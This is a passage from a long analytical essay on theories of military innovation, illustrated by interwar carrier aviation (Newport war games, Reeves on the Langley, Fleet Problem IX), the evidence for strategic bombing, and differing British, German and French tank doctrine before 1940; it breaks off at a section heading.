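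Troops in contact with an enemy can learn things about a new technology that they could not learn from any trial, and a unit that tries something foolish usually wastes little money. When headquarters is uncertain, these troops are free to experiment because nobody has yet written the rules. A peacetime unit has the same freedom but much less reason to use it.

A unit's good local fix can also fail to spread to the rest of the service. Griffin finds several warnings of this in the research that followed Grissom's article. Sergio Catignani, who studied the British army in Afghanistan, found that skilful improvisation by units may reduce the pressure on the army as a whole to learn. Nina Kollars, who studied the gun trucks that American soldiers improvised to protect convoys, found that informal networks could solve the immediate problem without leading to anything permanent.

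Air National Guard fighter pilots and programmers at the Georgia Institute of Technology built FalconView, a mapping and flight-planning program, for the personal computers that were spreading in the early 1990s. It became popular because novices could use it quickly, but it came into conflict with the official bureaucracy. Jon Lindsay recounts this history in *Information Technology and Military Power*. According to the introduction to a Texas National Security Review roundtable that discusses the book, the case shows that experiments by users need some link to the institution to last.

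Rosen would presumably count most of these changes as reforms, since they helped units do what they were already supposed to do. Grissom's evidence that war produces innovation and Rosen's finding that wartime innovation is slow and late therefore conflict much less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of change.

### A cheap, disruptive and unproven technology

The explanations lead to different expectations about a technology that costs little, threatens the careers of established officers and has not yet proved effective in a war.

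| Explanation | Expected response | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian pressure | Services buy the technology but keep their doctrine until a growing threat alarms civilians | A service reorganises in a calm period without being pushed |
| Promotion | Little lasts until senior officers create careers in the technology, and then change takes decades | A new branch survives without any route to high command |
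| Rivalry between services | A service moves quickly if the technology would let it take over another's mission | Services that have agreed to share the mission change their doctrine anyway |
| Culture | Each force uses the technology in a way that suits its existing beliefs | Forces with very different traditions use it alike |
| Adoption capacity | Many states acquire it, and flexible forces gain on established ones | The leading forces reorganise first |
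| Change from below | Units find uses before headquarters has a doctrine, mostly in wartime | Units that have the technology wait for instructions |

A low price lets more states try the technology and lets individual units buy it without asking. But a cheap technology brings a service little extra budget, so services have less to fight over, and few senior officers will have staked their careers on a large programme. The most likely result is wide use with little reorganisation, which would fit most of the six explanations. Unfortunately, a sensible army would also do this if it were hedging by buying early and reorganising late.

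Posen and Rosen disagree most sharply about speed. Posen's theory implies that frightened civilians could change a service within a few years, while Rosen's implies that lasting change takes much longer, however frightened they are. *Operationalizing Sea Power*, a study of US Navy doctrine from 1946 to 2016, concluded that civilian intervention could play a part but seemed unable to make a change last, because organisations went back to their preferred path as soon as the pressure lifted. The changes that lasted had sustained attention from leaders, suited the service's culture, and came when the service was able to learn. This supports Rosen on durability but does not refute Posen on speed, since fear may well produce fast changes that last about as long as the fear does.

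### Why the cases do not settle it

British air defence shows how hard it is to separate the causes of military change. Posen credits ministers, and Rosen credits earlier work by the Royal Air Force. Lindsay stresses that defending an island against bombers was a well-defined problem, which suited a centralised system. All three explanations are true. A growing threat tends to bring more money, more attention from politicians, faster promotion and keener rivalry between services, so historians seldom find one cause without the others.

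The research also covers few cases. Coté compared two programmes, Kier two countries and Adamsky three, and Isaacson and colleagues observed that most research concerned great powers and big wars. Isaacson and colleagues combined the explanations in sequence: threats supply the incentive to change, a cohesive society supplies the resources, and senior advocates and open career paths turn those resources into a new way of fighting. But they thought an analyst must still study the state's strategy before predicting anything. That advice is sensible, but a framework with so many parts can be made to fit almost any outcome.

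None of the explanations establishes whether a service was wrong to resist, and outsiders may still be unable to tell inertia from honest doubt.

Trials offer one way to tell honest doubt from career protection. In the worked example, a cheap and conclusive trial was worth having at almost any estimate of *p*, so a service that honestly doubts a weapon should usually want one. A service protecting careers has reason to avoid the trial, or to design it so that no result could require a reorganisation. This way of telling them apart fails when only poor trials are available, because a service with honest doubts may reasonably refuse those too.

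## How did interwar navies and air forces decide what aircraft were for?

Aviation between the world wars is a good case for that test, because several services had the same unproven weapon at the same time and some tested it far more thoroughly than others. By 1918 aircraft had flown from ships and bombed towns, but people did not know whether they could sink a battleship that was moving and firing back, or whether bombing could make a country surrender. The US Navy spent two decades on fairly cheap trials that bore on the first question. British and American believers in strategic bombing (attacking an enemy's cities and industry instead of its armed forces) mostly argued from theory.

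### The Royal Navy's lead

Britain finished the First World War well ahead in naval aviation. In February 1921 William Sims, who had commanded American naval forces in Europe, told Congress that the British had five or six carriers, and aircraft "almost ludicrously superior" to American ones (Horwood and Price, 2021, *'A Fundamental Weapon'*). The United States did not yet have a carrier.

Most historians blame the loss of this lead on Britain's decision in April 1918 to merge the army's and navy's flying services into the Royal Air Force (RAF), the world's first independent air force. The naval pilots who had experimented with attacks from carriers moved to the RAF. A separate Fleet Air Arm returned in 1924, but under what Tsukamoto, in *Naval Air Operation*, calls "dual control", in which the RAF still oversaw the design and production of the aircraft. In 1937 Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister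 for the co-ordination of defence, recommended that the Admiralty take the Fleet Air Arm back. The Admiralty regained full control on 24 May 1939, three months before the war, according to the Fleet Air Arm Officers' Association's *On this day 24 May 1939* (2013).

Van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, explains how this arrangement held back British carrier aviation. Young officers who wanted to fly joined the RAF, where advancement depended on believing in the bomber, so the navy had no senior aviators to argue for carriers. The RAF also opposed carriers with room for more aircraft, because the extra aircraft would have come out of its fixed total. The officers who stayed in the navy were interested in aviation, but they thought the First World War had already shown that its purpose was to find the enemy fleet and help battleships hit it, so they saw little reason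 to look for another.

Benbow (2017), in *British naval aviation in World War II*, blames the RAF for giving maritime aviation a very low priority, but also blames a shortage of money, unclear national strategy, and the Admiralty's own slowness to appreciate what aircraft could do to warships.

The First Lord of the Admiralty gave Parliament these figures for naval aircraft:

| Year | Britain | United States | Japan |
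|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 139 | 464 | 250 |
| 1937 | 204 | 709 | 461 |
| 1938 | 214 | 705 | 271 |

The gap is smaller than it looks. In Hansard (1937), the record of Parliament, the minister warned that the British figures were not comparable with the others because they left out aircraft that the RAF controlled but had not allotted to ships. His figures in Hansard (1938) exclude foreign land-based aircraft, which is presumably why the Japanese total fell by nearly two hundred. On that count, Japan had only about a quarter more naval aircraft than Britain. The American total still included 198 flying boats, but even without them it was more than twice the British total.

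### Ships that nobody had planned

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and carriers of the five largest navies. The United States and Japan had half-built large warships that they could no longer finish, and the treaty let each convert two of them into carriers. The American pair, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, entered service in late 1927. Each displaced more than 33,000 tons, could steam at 33 knots and carried over 80 aircraft. Van Tol says Britain ended up "learning the wrong lessons from the wrong ships". It already had carriers, designed before anyone knew what carrier operations required.

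Tsukamoto partly blames the treaty, because it kept Britain from building new large carriers to experiment with. Van Tol puts more weight on money, and he is probably right. The treaty classed the carriers that existed in 1921 as experimental and let their owners replace them at any age, so Britain could have replaced its own within its tonnage limit if the Treasury had paid.

The Americans owed their best carriers to the treaty rather than to their own plans. In 1921 Sims, the Navy's most eminent carrier enthusiast, wanted to convert six battleships and leave the fast battlecruisers alone. The treaty led the Navy to convert battlecruisers instead, and their speed turned out to matter a great deal. Van Tol suggests that the treaty may also have protected the carrier budget, because an unrestrained battleship race with Britain might have crowded out spending on carriers and their aircraft.

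### What officers learned on a floor in Newport

After the war Sims became president of the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, where officers fought mock battles with model ships. The staff assigned the models the speeds and guns of real ships and updated these as intelligence came in. Experienced aviators set the limits on what aircraft could do in these games. When a congressman asked Sims whether other officers shared his view of aviation, he replied that the college would give one group of students a fleet with many carriers and another a fleet of battleships, and have them fight.

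According to Murray's *Two Lectures* (2002), the most important result was that carrier aircraft attack in pulses, whereas battleships fire in a more or less steady stream and can turn their guns on the surviving enemy ships as the battle goes on. A carrier has to launch its aircraft, recover them and rearm them before it can attack again, so the damage depends on how many aircraft it can send at once.

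The number of aircraft in a single raid matters so much because defenders can stop only so many at once. Suppose they can stop ten in any one raid. A carrier that sends 42 aircraft in three raids of 14 gets 12 of them through. If it sends all 42 together, it gets 32 through.

In a war game at the end of 1923, the American side had five carriers and the British side four. The Americans launched 200 aircraft together and damaged the enemy carriers and a battleship. Officers concluded that a fleet should strike first, beginning with the enemy's carriers, and that it needed a proper plan for air defence. The US Navy then had no operational carrier, only the *Langley*, a converted coal ship that it used for experiments.

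The games also led to some poor advice. In January 1925 the college matched two large American carriers against six smaller British ones, with about the same number of aircraft on each side. After 87 moves, bombs had put both American flight decks out of action, while all six British carriers were still operating. The staff recommended building more small carriers. In 1927 a Navy board proposed five carriers of the *Ranger* design, which van Tol calls unsatisfactory. The Navy built only one, and he thinks buying all five might have left the Americans, like the British, with the wrong ships.

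That result made sense under the rules. A damaged deck stops all of a ship's aircraft at once, so six decks are safer than two. But the war games at Newport could not show how a small ship would handle the heavier aircraft of the next decade, or how many aircraft a real crew could launch. The whole argument for pulses depended on that launch number.

### Reeves and the *Langley*

Joseph Reeves attended the college in 1923 and then ran its tactics department. In 1925 he took command of the *Langley* and set out to launch and land as many aircraft as possible. Within a year, according to Murray, he had raised the number the ship could operate in simulated combat from 14 to 48.

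Most of this gain came from how the crew used the deck. Cables stretched across it caught each aircraft as it landed. Lowering each aircraft into the hangar before the next could land made recovery slow and limited the ship to as many aircraft as the hangar held. Reeves's crew instead pushed each aircraft forward and parked it on deck, behind a barrier that would stop the next one if it missed the cables. They also learned to refuel and rearm aircraft much faster. Some longer-serving aviators thought all this dangerous, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*, but Reeves's safety record was excellent and his methods became the basis of American carrier flying.

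Reeves would have learned little about deck handling by waiting for news from abroad, because British carriers usually cleared the deck after each landing and so never found the limit he was testing.

He needed protection and money to run such trials, and both came largely from the Bureau of Aeronautics, which the Navy created in 1921 and Rear Admiral William Moffett led until his death in 1933. According to *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011), the bureau set the requirements for new aircraft, drew up the aviation budget, ran its own factory and controlled pilot training. Van Tol notes that these powers let it pay for arresting gear and better engines without fighting for them each year. Moffett also helped defeat the campaign for an American equivalent of the RAF. After a presidential board reported in 1925, Congress required that aviators command the Navy's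 carriers, which created the kind of career path that Rosen thinks lasting change needs.

### Panama, 1929

The Navy held large annual exercises called Fleet Problems from 1923 to 1940. Many of the ideas that officers tested in them came from the Naval War College in Newport. The college often supplied the umpires too, and they brought the results back for the next year's war games.

In Fleet Problem IX, an exercise held in January 1929, a Black force tried to disable the Panama Canal and a Blue force defended it, with one of the new large carriers on each side. Admiral William Pratt, who commanded Black, planned to send his striking force by an indirect southern route, but the exercise budget did not cover fuel for all his destroyers to make the journey. Reeves, who by then commanded the fleet's aircraft, proposed sending *Saratoga* with a single cruiser. Pratt agreed, partly to save fuel,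 and so created the independent carrier force that naval historians celebrate.

Reeves closed to within 140 miles of the canal. At 5:48 a.m. on 26 January, *Saratoga* began launching 70 aircraft (*Time* magazine's *Canal Destroyed* put the number at 45). They reached two sets of locks at about seven and took the defenders completely by surprise. The umpires ruled the locks destroyed. The defenders brought down no Black aircraft, though several ran short of fuel and had to land and surrender.

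Blue battleships then came upon *Saratoga* in fog at close range, and the umpires ruled her sunk. Shortly afterwards, a submarine also made a simulated kill on her. The day before the raid, Black battleships had emerged from a squall and caught *Lexington* as she launched aircraft. She should have been out of the exercise, but the umpires wanted to keep her in and reduced her speed to 18 knots instead. Later *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, the Navy's two most valuable experimental ships, exchanged simulated gunfire from about nine miles.

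The exercise showed that a fast carrier could cross open ocean and launch a massed strike on a distant target at dawn. It also showed that a carrier was vulnerable to any warship that got close, at least before radar. An umpire decided what the bombs would have done to the locks, so the exercise did not test that. The fleet commander, Admiral Henry Wiley, worried about the danger to the carriers, while Pratt thought that the canal was worth losing a carrier. Both judgements fit the evidence, because the Navy had only two modern carriers and whether to risk one depended on how the rest of the war would go.

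Later exercises also favoured using carriers to attack. The Naval History and Heritage Command records that in 1930 superiors criticised an admiral for holding his carriers back in a defensive role, and that in 1932 a mock air attack on Pearl Harbor succeeded. After that, the Navy learned more slowly. Van Tol found no record that Newport studied during the 1930s how several carriers should work together, which puzzles him because Reeves commanded the whole fleet in the mid-1930s.

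### Japan's route

The Japanese navy reached a similar point without quite the same help. It set up a Naval Aviation Department in 1927 and grouped carriers and destroyers into a First Carrier Division in 1928, so that they could train regularly with the battle fleet. Its staff college studied carrier operations, and an air group at Yokosuka tested the college's findings. The navy assigned particular ships and units to work intensively on one tactic at a time, such as torpedo attack or dive-bombing, and circulated what they learned.

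Japan could also base aircraft on islands. Its planners expected to meet an American fleet crossing the Pacific, and they developed land-based naval bombers with a combat radius of 650 miles to attack it on the way. Carriers were one of several ways to wear that fleet down before the battleships met.

Civilians had little to do with any of this, since Japan's navy minister was always a serving officer. That counts against Posen's view that services need civilians to push them. Tsukamoto's dissertation, *Japan's "Carrier Revolution" in the Interwar Period* (2016), credits the changes to senior officers who reorganised the navy on their own initiative. The same officers limited what they achieved through two practices that kept the number of influential aviators small. They had promised naval academy graduates promotion as far as captain, and they funded personnel only after settling the equipment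 budget.

### Buying both

None of the three navies gave up battleships in peacetime. Britain's 1936 building programme included two battleships and two large carriers. Japan's 1937 programme also included two of each, and its battleships were the largest ever built. In July 1940 the US Congress authorised 18 carriers and seven battleships in a single act.

This hedging was reasonable. Carrier aircraft could not lift bombs heavy enough to hurt an armoured ship until stronger airframes and engines arrived after 1927, and torpedo attacks on well-defended ships were close to suicidal. An admiral who trusted battleships in 1925 was right about the aircraft available at the time. By the late 1930s the case for carriers was much better, but nobody could be sure from exercises how many bombs would hit a ship that was shooting back.

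In 1939, Admiral Ernest King's guidance on carriers still warned against using them for sustained strikes. Jones (2026) argues in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* that the U.S. Navy saw what its exercises implied but interpreted the results according to its belief that a battle between battleships would decide a war.

Combat showed within about eighteen months that aircraft could sink large warships that were moving and firing back, which had been an open question since 1918. In November 1940 about twenty obsolescent British biplanes put three Italian battleships out of action in harbour at Taranto. On 7 December 1941 Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with 350 aircraft from six carriers and disabled most of the battleships of the US Pacific Fleet. Three days later Japanese land-based naval bombers sank *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse* off Malaya while both ships were under way and firing back.

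The Americans also still had much to learn about using carriers when they entered the war. In 1942 they operated them singly or in loose pairs, and their radio procedures and fighter control were poor. By the end of October they had lost two of the five first-line carriers they had in 1939. Jones dates the mature system, with several carriers fighting as one group, to early 1944. By then strike planners preferred a continuous flow of aircraft over the target to the pulse.

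### The bomber and its evidence

Giulio Douhet, an Italian general, argued in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that bombers would get past any defence and break a nation's will by destroying its cities. Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF through the 1920s, held similar views about civilian morale. Horwood and Price compare the RAF's staff college to a monastery that taught a fixed doctrine and assumed the means of carrying it out would present no difficulty.

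American airmen preferred precision bombing. Their Air Corps Tactical School taught that bombers flying high in daylight could hit the few factories that an enemy's "industrial web" depended on. Murray stresses that they had no particular enemy in mind, so they used the American economy as their model, and Germany's turned out to have quite different weak points. They also assumed that enemy defences would be weak and would not adapt. The German air force, by contrast, had studied the last war closely and developed air support for its army as well as bombing.

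Advocates of air power did run tests, though the best-known American one was closer to a demonstration. In July 1921 Billy Mitchell's airmen used seven 2,000-pound bombs to sink the captured German battleship *Ostfriesland*, which was anchored and undefended. No carrier aircraft could then have lifted a bomb that heavy. The Navy had wanted to examine the damage at intervals, but Mitchell kept bombing past an agreed limit. As a result, engineers learned much less than they might have from a test that showed the public bombs could sink a ship, which the Navy already believed.

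Murray thinks the central claims about bombing were largely unprovable before a war, and that is partly a fair excuse for not testing them. A navy can use half its fleet to play the enemy in an exercise, but an air force can't bomb its own cities to see whether the inhabitants give up. Some of the claims were testable, though. Testing whether a crew could find a town at night, for example, required little more than a camera and a night flight over England.

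The RAF got its answer in August 1941. By then its bombers had gone over mainly to night attack, because German fighters had shot down too many by day. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, asked a civil servant named D. M. Butt to examine more than 600 photographs that bombers had taken on raids in June and July. Butt counted a crew as successful if it had come within five miles of its target, a circle of nearly eighty square miles. Among the crews who reported that they had attacked, he found these proportions inside the circle:

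| Conditions | Crews within five miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| New moon | 1 in 15 |

About a third of the aircraft sent out did not report an attack, so somewhat more than a fifth of the whole force came within five miles of the target.

Britain kept relying on the bomber. In February 1942 the Air Staff directed crews to aim at the built-up areas of German cities, which were large enough to hit, and the first good radio aid to navigation came into use in March. Evidence of the bombers' inaccuracy would have been easy to act on in 1935, but by 1942 it could change only the choice of target, because Britain had committed much of its industry to heavy bombers and had few other ways to attack Germany.

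American airmen had almost three years of fighting between other countries to learn from before they bombed Europe. Murray writes that by 1940 their doctrine had become dogma, and that they judged British and German experience irrelevant. They changed their minds after two attacks on the ball-bearing works at Schweinfurt in 1943, in each of which they lost about sixty bombers.

### Experiment, organisation or luck

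Friedman (2018) argues in *Winning a Future War* that war gaming at the Naval War College in Newport made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to the American navy of 1945. Chester Nimitz, who had attended the college and commanded in the Pacific, said in 1960 that, because of the games, nothing in the war had surprised him except the Japanese kamikaze attacks. That was generous to the college, given the navy's setbacks in 1942. Some earlier historians of the games rated them less highly, and Jones credits wartime learning more than the games.

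The two sides are partly explaining different things. The Newport idea of the pulse, followed by Reeves's work on the *Langley*, explains why American carriers entered the war with large air groups, and it is hard to see what else would. Neither explains much about how to run four carriers together, which officers worked out in combat.

Organisation seems to have mattered mostly because it determined who could experiment. The American and Japanese navies owned their aircraft and learned quickly, while the Royal Navy did not own its aircraft and fell behind. But the American and Japanese navies also had better hulls, and both expected to fight across the Pacific, far from friendly airfields. Britain had to worry about bombers over London and about European enemies with almost no naval aviation. Tsukamoto reports Geoffrey Till's view that these strategic circumstances mattered most. Three navies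 are too few to separate the causes. Till's chapter, *Adopting the aircraft carrier* (2012), first printed in 1996, concludes that all three underestimated naval air power and differed only in degree, with the British underestimating it most and the Japanese least.

The RAF did test some of its ideas carefully. In 1936 it ran trials at Biggin Hill, an airfield near London, to work out how radar reports could guide fighters to incoming bombers. But its independence rested on the bomber, so a failed night-navigation trial would have hurt it in a way that a failed fighter trial would not. That fits the suspicion that services avoid tests whose failure would badly damage them, but it does not prove it, because a small air force in the 1920s was short of money for everything. Horwood and Price also repeat a warning that historians have tended to interpret Trenchard's early ideas in light of the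 RAF's wartime bombing of cities.

The carrier's success owed something to luck, most visibly in its timing. The American navy got its large carriers from a treaty and sent *Saratoga* off alone because it was short of fuel. Pearl Harbor then removed the battleships that might have competed for the leading role. By 1941, engines had also improved just enough to make the carrier's advocates right. If war had come in 1930, after the same games and exercises, the battleship would probably have kept the leading role.

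## Why did armies with similar tanks use them so differently?

Armies had more evidence about tanks than advocates of bombing had about bombing, because hundreds of tanks had fought on the Western Front. But that experience supported more than one conclusion. On 8 August 1918, near Amiens, British and Commonwealth infantry advanced up to eight miles in a day with the help of tanks and aircraft. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Military Lessons of the First World War* (2018), the tanks of the time broke down easily and were vulnerable to anti-tank weapons, so too few remained to repeat the success before the armistice. The Allies won mainly through short infantry advances behind extremely heavy artillery fire.

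An officer could conclude that tanks should help infantry and artillery do what had already worked, or that faster and more reliable tanks, no longer tied to infantry, would make such slow fighting unnecessary. By 1940 the French army had mostly taken the cautious view, and the British had built armoured divisions based on the bold one. The German army had developed a method that drew on both.

### Tank numbers in May 1940

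Germany did not beat France by having more tanks. Murray and O'Leary (2002), in *Military Transformation and Legacy Forces*, give these figures for the campaign:

| Army | Type | Tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Light Mark I and Mark II | 1,478 |
| Germany | Czech-built | 334 |
| Germany | Mark III and Mark IV | 627 |
| **Germany** | **All** | **2,439** |
| France | Modern | 674 |
| France | Other | 2,535 |
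| Britain | All | 310 |
| **France and Britain** | **All** | **3,519** |

Three-fifths of the German tanks were of two light types already obsolete when they entered production in 1934, and one of these, the Mark I, carried only machine guns. Murray and O'Leary rate the modern French tanks as superior in most respects even to the Mark III and Mark IV. Other historians count fewer French tanks. Doughty, in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*, gives about 2,430 as the number available on the western front, almost exactly the German number. The Allies had more tanks on either count when British tanks are included.

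The German and French armies even had similar proportions of mobile divisions. Germany had ten panzer (armoured) and eight motorised infantry divisions, alongside 118 ordinary ones. Conetta counts 18 French mechanised and motorised divisions, alongside about 118 of the older kind. The Germans put nearly all their panzer divisions into a few large groups, but the French, according to Doughty, spread three armoured divisions, three mechanised divisions and 27 separate tank battalions among eight armies.

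### Britain expects tanks to fight alone

Britain was the first country to use tanks in battle, and in 1927 its army became the first to test a complete mechanised force in peacetime. The Experimental Mechanised Force combined tanks, armoured cars, motorised infantry and artillery, and it exercised for two summers. The best-known British enthusiasts were J. F. C. Fuller, who had planned tank operations in the First World War, and Basil Liddell Hart, a former infantry captain who became a military journalist. Both wanted an army in which tanks did most of the fighting. Tanks in a mixed force had to wait for slower vehicles, and many Royal Tank Corps officers took this as a reason for tanks to operate without the other arms.

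In 1934 the British army tried again to combine its tank brigade with motorised infantry and artillery. The mixed force did badly in its main exercise, under conditions that favoured its opponents. Afterwards Percy Hobart, the tank brigade's commander, who preferred a brigade that fought almost unaided, had more influence than the advocates of a mixed division. The armoured divisions that Britain formed at the end of the decade had many tanks but little infantry or artillery. The army also bought slow, heavily armoured tanks to accompany the infantry, but it kept them in separate brigades, so the crews of its fast tanks got little practice working with anyone else.

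### Germany adds tanks to an older method

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks. Its commander, Hans von Seeckt, set up 57 committees to study the First World War. By 1923 the army had turned their findings into a combined-arms doctrine, in which infantry, artillery and other branches supported one another and junior commanders decided how to carry out their orders. Although the army still had no tanks in 1933, its manual of that year gave armoured vehicles a leading part in exploiting a breakthrough.

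German officers were therefore fitting tanks into a way of fighting they already knew. Erwin Rommel, an infantryman with no experience of panzer units, took over a panzer division after the Polish campaign and was leading it very successfully within months. Murray and O'Leary attribute such easy transfers to the common doctrine. Radio also mattered because it let commanders redirect fast-moving units. Conetta lists it among the main elements of the German method, along with close cooperation between tanks and aircraft.

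The German army took its time choosing how to organise its tanks. In 1935 it set up three panzer divisions, along with separate tank battalions for infantry support, several "light" divisions that mixed tanks, infantry and cavalry, and some motorised infantry divisions. It spent three years comparing them in exercises, while its general staff worked through problems on paper that its units could not yet attempt. In 1938 it created three more panzer divisions and disbanded the separate battalions. It kept four light divisions to test them in a war, and after the invasion of Poland in September 1939 it turned them into panzer divisions.

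Germany was cautious partly because of money and fuel, since it at first had almost no secure source of oil. Senior officers were also doubtful. Gerd von Rundstedt, who commanded the army group that later broke through in France, told the tank enthusiast Heinz Guderian after one manoeuvre that it was "all nonsense". According to Murray and O'Leary, most senior officers weren't convinced that panzer divisions could break deep into enemy territory until the Polish campaign. The German army had hedged much as recommended in the worked example, by paying for several small trials before it reorganised further.

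### France ties tanks to a citizen army

The French army planned to fight what it called a methodical battle, in which artillery prepared each short advance and higher headquarters controlled the pace. Tanks that helped the infantry forward were enough for this. Liddell Hart reported in *The Armies of Europe* (December 1936) that most of France's 22 tank battalions still had slow, slightly renovated machines from the First World War. The method did not need much radio either. According to Small Wars Journal, the army spent 0.15 per cent of its budget on communications equipment between 1923 and 1939 and relied on field telephones and couriers.

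The French cavalry formed a "light mechanised" division in 1935, and the army decided in 1935–36 to build armoured divisions in response to the German ones. But it designed them to support infantry and did not field the first until September 1939. They also competed for money with lighter tanks, aircraft and the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications on the German border that took about a fifth of defence spending.

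Politics also narrowed the debate. Many French politicians believed that a republic should rely on mobilising its citizens, partly because they feared a professional army might turn against the government or start wars. In 1934 Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, proposed a force of 100,000 volunteers built mainly around tanks, and suggested that France might sometimes want to strike first. Léon Blum, the Socialist leader, called such ideas a "menace to peace". Doughty concludes that Parliament and the army rejected a tank force more because it seemed to violate republican principles than because they had judged its military value.

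Kier's explanation, that French officers thought short-service conscripts could not attack effectively, fits this history well. But Conetta doubts that France could have afforded a professional army anyway, since he puts its economy by 1940 at about a third the size of Germany's.

Even a massed French tank force would have had little help from the air. The French air force wanted to bomb enemy cities and industry, and resisted the army's requests for support. Ministers who favoured bombing alternated with ministers who favoured supporting the army, and in the turmoil purges removed more than half of the air force's officers. In May 1940 France had 4,360 modern military aircraft worldwide, but many were in crates or at distant airfields. The four Allied air forces together had only 1,610 combat aircraft in the theatre, against 3,270 German ones.

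### Spain gives everyone the answer they expected

The Spanish Civil War of 1936–39 might have settled some of these arguments, because both sides used modern tanks and aircraft. Historians generally say that the Germans learned from the war and that the Soviets, who had also sent men and equipment, did not. Searle considers this too simple in *Ideology and Total War*, and shows how much political loyalties affected the lessons British observers drew.

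The British government knew little about the Spanish Civil War. In August 1936 its intelligence officers said that the press was their main source. In January 1937 the War Office described its estimates of the two sides' numbers, weapons and morale as largely guesswork. The Foreign Office opposed posting a military representative to General Franco's Nationalist forces, so the War Office relied on private visitors, many of whom favoured Franco.

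Liddell Hart, who never visited the Spanish Civil War, concluded from it that defence was stronger than attack, which supported his existing view that Britain should keep its army out of Europe. Tom Wintringham, a communist who had fought for the Republic, concluded from its heavy tank losses at Brunete that tanks would not replace infantry. Fuller, by then a member of the British Union of Fascists, went to Spain three times and admired Franco. He had more reason than most to find that the war vindicated tanks, but he judged that its terrain, armies and types of tank offered no clear lesson for a European war.

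Even an impartial observer would have found the Spanish Civil War hard to interpret. An April 1938 newspaper article, *War in Spain*, gave the ever-increasing power of the defence as the war's first lesson and noted that attacking tanks had often failed against anti-tank guns, but it also said that those tanks were few and badly handled. According to Conetta, the French army reviewed the use of armour in Spain and found its prejudices confirmed. Germany went on creating panzer divisions.

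Spain was a poor trial of the tank. Suppose it had a 60 per cent chance of giving the right result, and it seemed to show tanks failing. An army that had put *p*, the chance that the weapon works, at 0.4 should then lower it to about 0.31. An army that had started at 0.8 should lower it only to about 0.73, still far higher than 0.43, the threshold in the worked example for committing to the weapon. Both armies could weigh the evidence correctly and still disagree about as much as before.

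### An overstretched army takes a gamble

Kendrick Kuo's *Dangerous Changes* argues that innovation is most likely to harm an overstretched state, which may explain the British choice. According to his dissertation, *Military Magic*, as commitments grow and resources shrink, senior officers gamble on a radically new capability and cut older ones to fund it. In war, the service discovers that the new capability can't accomplish its missions alone and that losing the old ones has left it vulnerable. Its combat units then have to recover the older methods.

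The worked example suggests why the gamble appeals. If officers believe that the army's older capabilities can no longer do the job, they will count losing them as 0 instead of 5. Committing at *p* = 0.4 then seems to be worth 2, when it is really worth −1. They should still prefer a cheap trial, though. The British ran trials years before most other armies did, but they drew the wrong conclusions from the results.

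Britain certainly had the gap between commitments and resources. Its empire was at its largest after the First World War, while governments told the armed services to plan as if no major war would come for ten years. The army was short of soldiers, and tanks seemed likely to do the work of many.

Kuo tests the theory by comparing how British and German forces fought in the North African desert, where German troops under Rommel began arriving in February 1941. Although the open ground should have suited fast British tanks, the Germans often lured them toward anti-tank guns, including the 88 mm guns that German gunners had used against tanks in Spain. With little artillery or infantry alongside them, the British crews had no good way to silence the guns. The British failed to break through to the besieged port of Tobruk in June 1941, relieved it late that year at a heavy cost in tanks, and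 lost it in June 1942.

The British did better after they returned to older methods. The Eighth Army spent weeks rehearsing infantry, artillery, engineers and tanks together, then attacked at El Alamein behind a bombardment like those of 1918. According to Wavell Room's *Maximising Fighting Power*, the battle lasted from 23 October to 4 November 1942 and began when the army breached a defended belt of obstacles. The War Room contributor quoted earlier accepts Kuo's interpretation, describing the British concept as highly innovative but largely unsuited to the war the army had to fight. Those who concluded from Spain that tanks were weak were at least right about tanks without support.

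The desert campaign supports the later steps of Kuo's sequence, although the British also had unreliable tanks, frequent changes of commander, and a formidable opponent in Rommel. The same army had beaten much larger Italian forces in the winter of 1940–41, so its methods could work against some enemies.

The claim that overstretch caused the gamble is harder to accept. In the 1920s the German army, with 100,000 men and hostile neighbours, was at least as overstretched as the British, but it could not gamble on tanks because it was not allowed to have any. France, with allies to protect and an economy shrinking relative to Germany's, mostly held on to established methods. Kuo might answer that France spent heavily on defence and so was not short of resources, but then he would need a way to measure the gap between commitments and resources before anyone knows how the army behaved. He does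 have cases besides the British one, since he also applies the theory to the US Navy and Air Force before the Korean War and to the US Army's Pentomic divisions of the 1950s. Rosen had found no clear case of harmful innovation in the American record.

### Were the Germans bold or far-sighted?

Conetta explains Germany's early success differently. He thinks states that adopt a new way of fighting early usually do so because they will accept large risks, not because they predict the future better. He notes that since the French Revolution, early adopters have tended to be revolutionary or dictatorial regimes that wanted to overturn the international order. Nazi Germany wanted to redraw Europe's borders quickly against several strong opponents, which it could do only by taking risks that other governments would refuse. Such regimes don't value innovators more than others do. For example, Stalin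 had Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the leading Soviet theorist of armoured warfare, shot in 1937.

The campaign of 1940 supports him. Germany first planned a conservative attack in the west. It adopted the bold plan of sending most of its panzer divisions through the wooded hills of the Ardennes only after the Belgians captured a copy of the original plan and Hitler intervened. On 13 May German infantry crossed the river Meuse under fire, and some of the leading companies lost more than half their men. The tanks followed about fifteen hours after the first crossings, once engineers had built bridges. Guderian called the success "almost a miracle". If the French had held the river for a few more days, historians might now call the plan reckless.

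Germany's preparations in peacetime fit Conetta's argument less well. The British army gambled most heavily on what tanks could do by themselves, and Britain was a democracy content with the existing order. The German army compared several kinds of unit, kept more than nine-tenths of its divisions conventional, and had studied the last war unusually thoroughly. Overy (2024), in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, says that the German method came from First World War lessons that every participant could have learned. Appetite for risk seems to explain how Germany used its panzer divisions in 1940 much better than it explains how the army came to have good ones.

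Conetta notes that the same willingness to take risks led the Germans to attempt more in Russia than their forces could sustain. He does not claim that boldness leads to success, and his argument does not show it.

### Who had time to learn from the Germans

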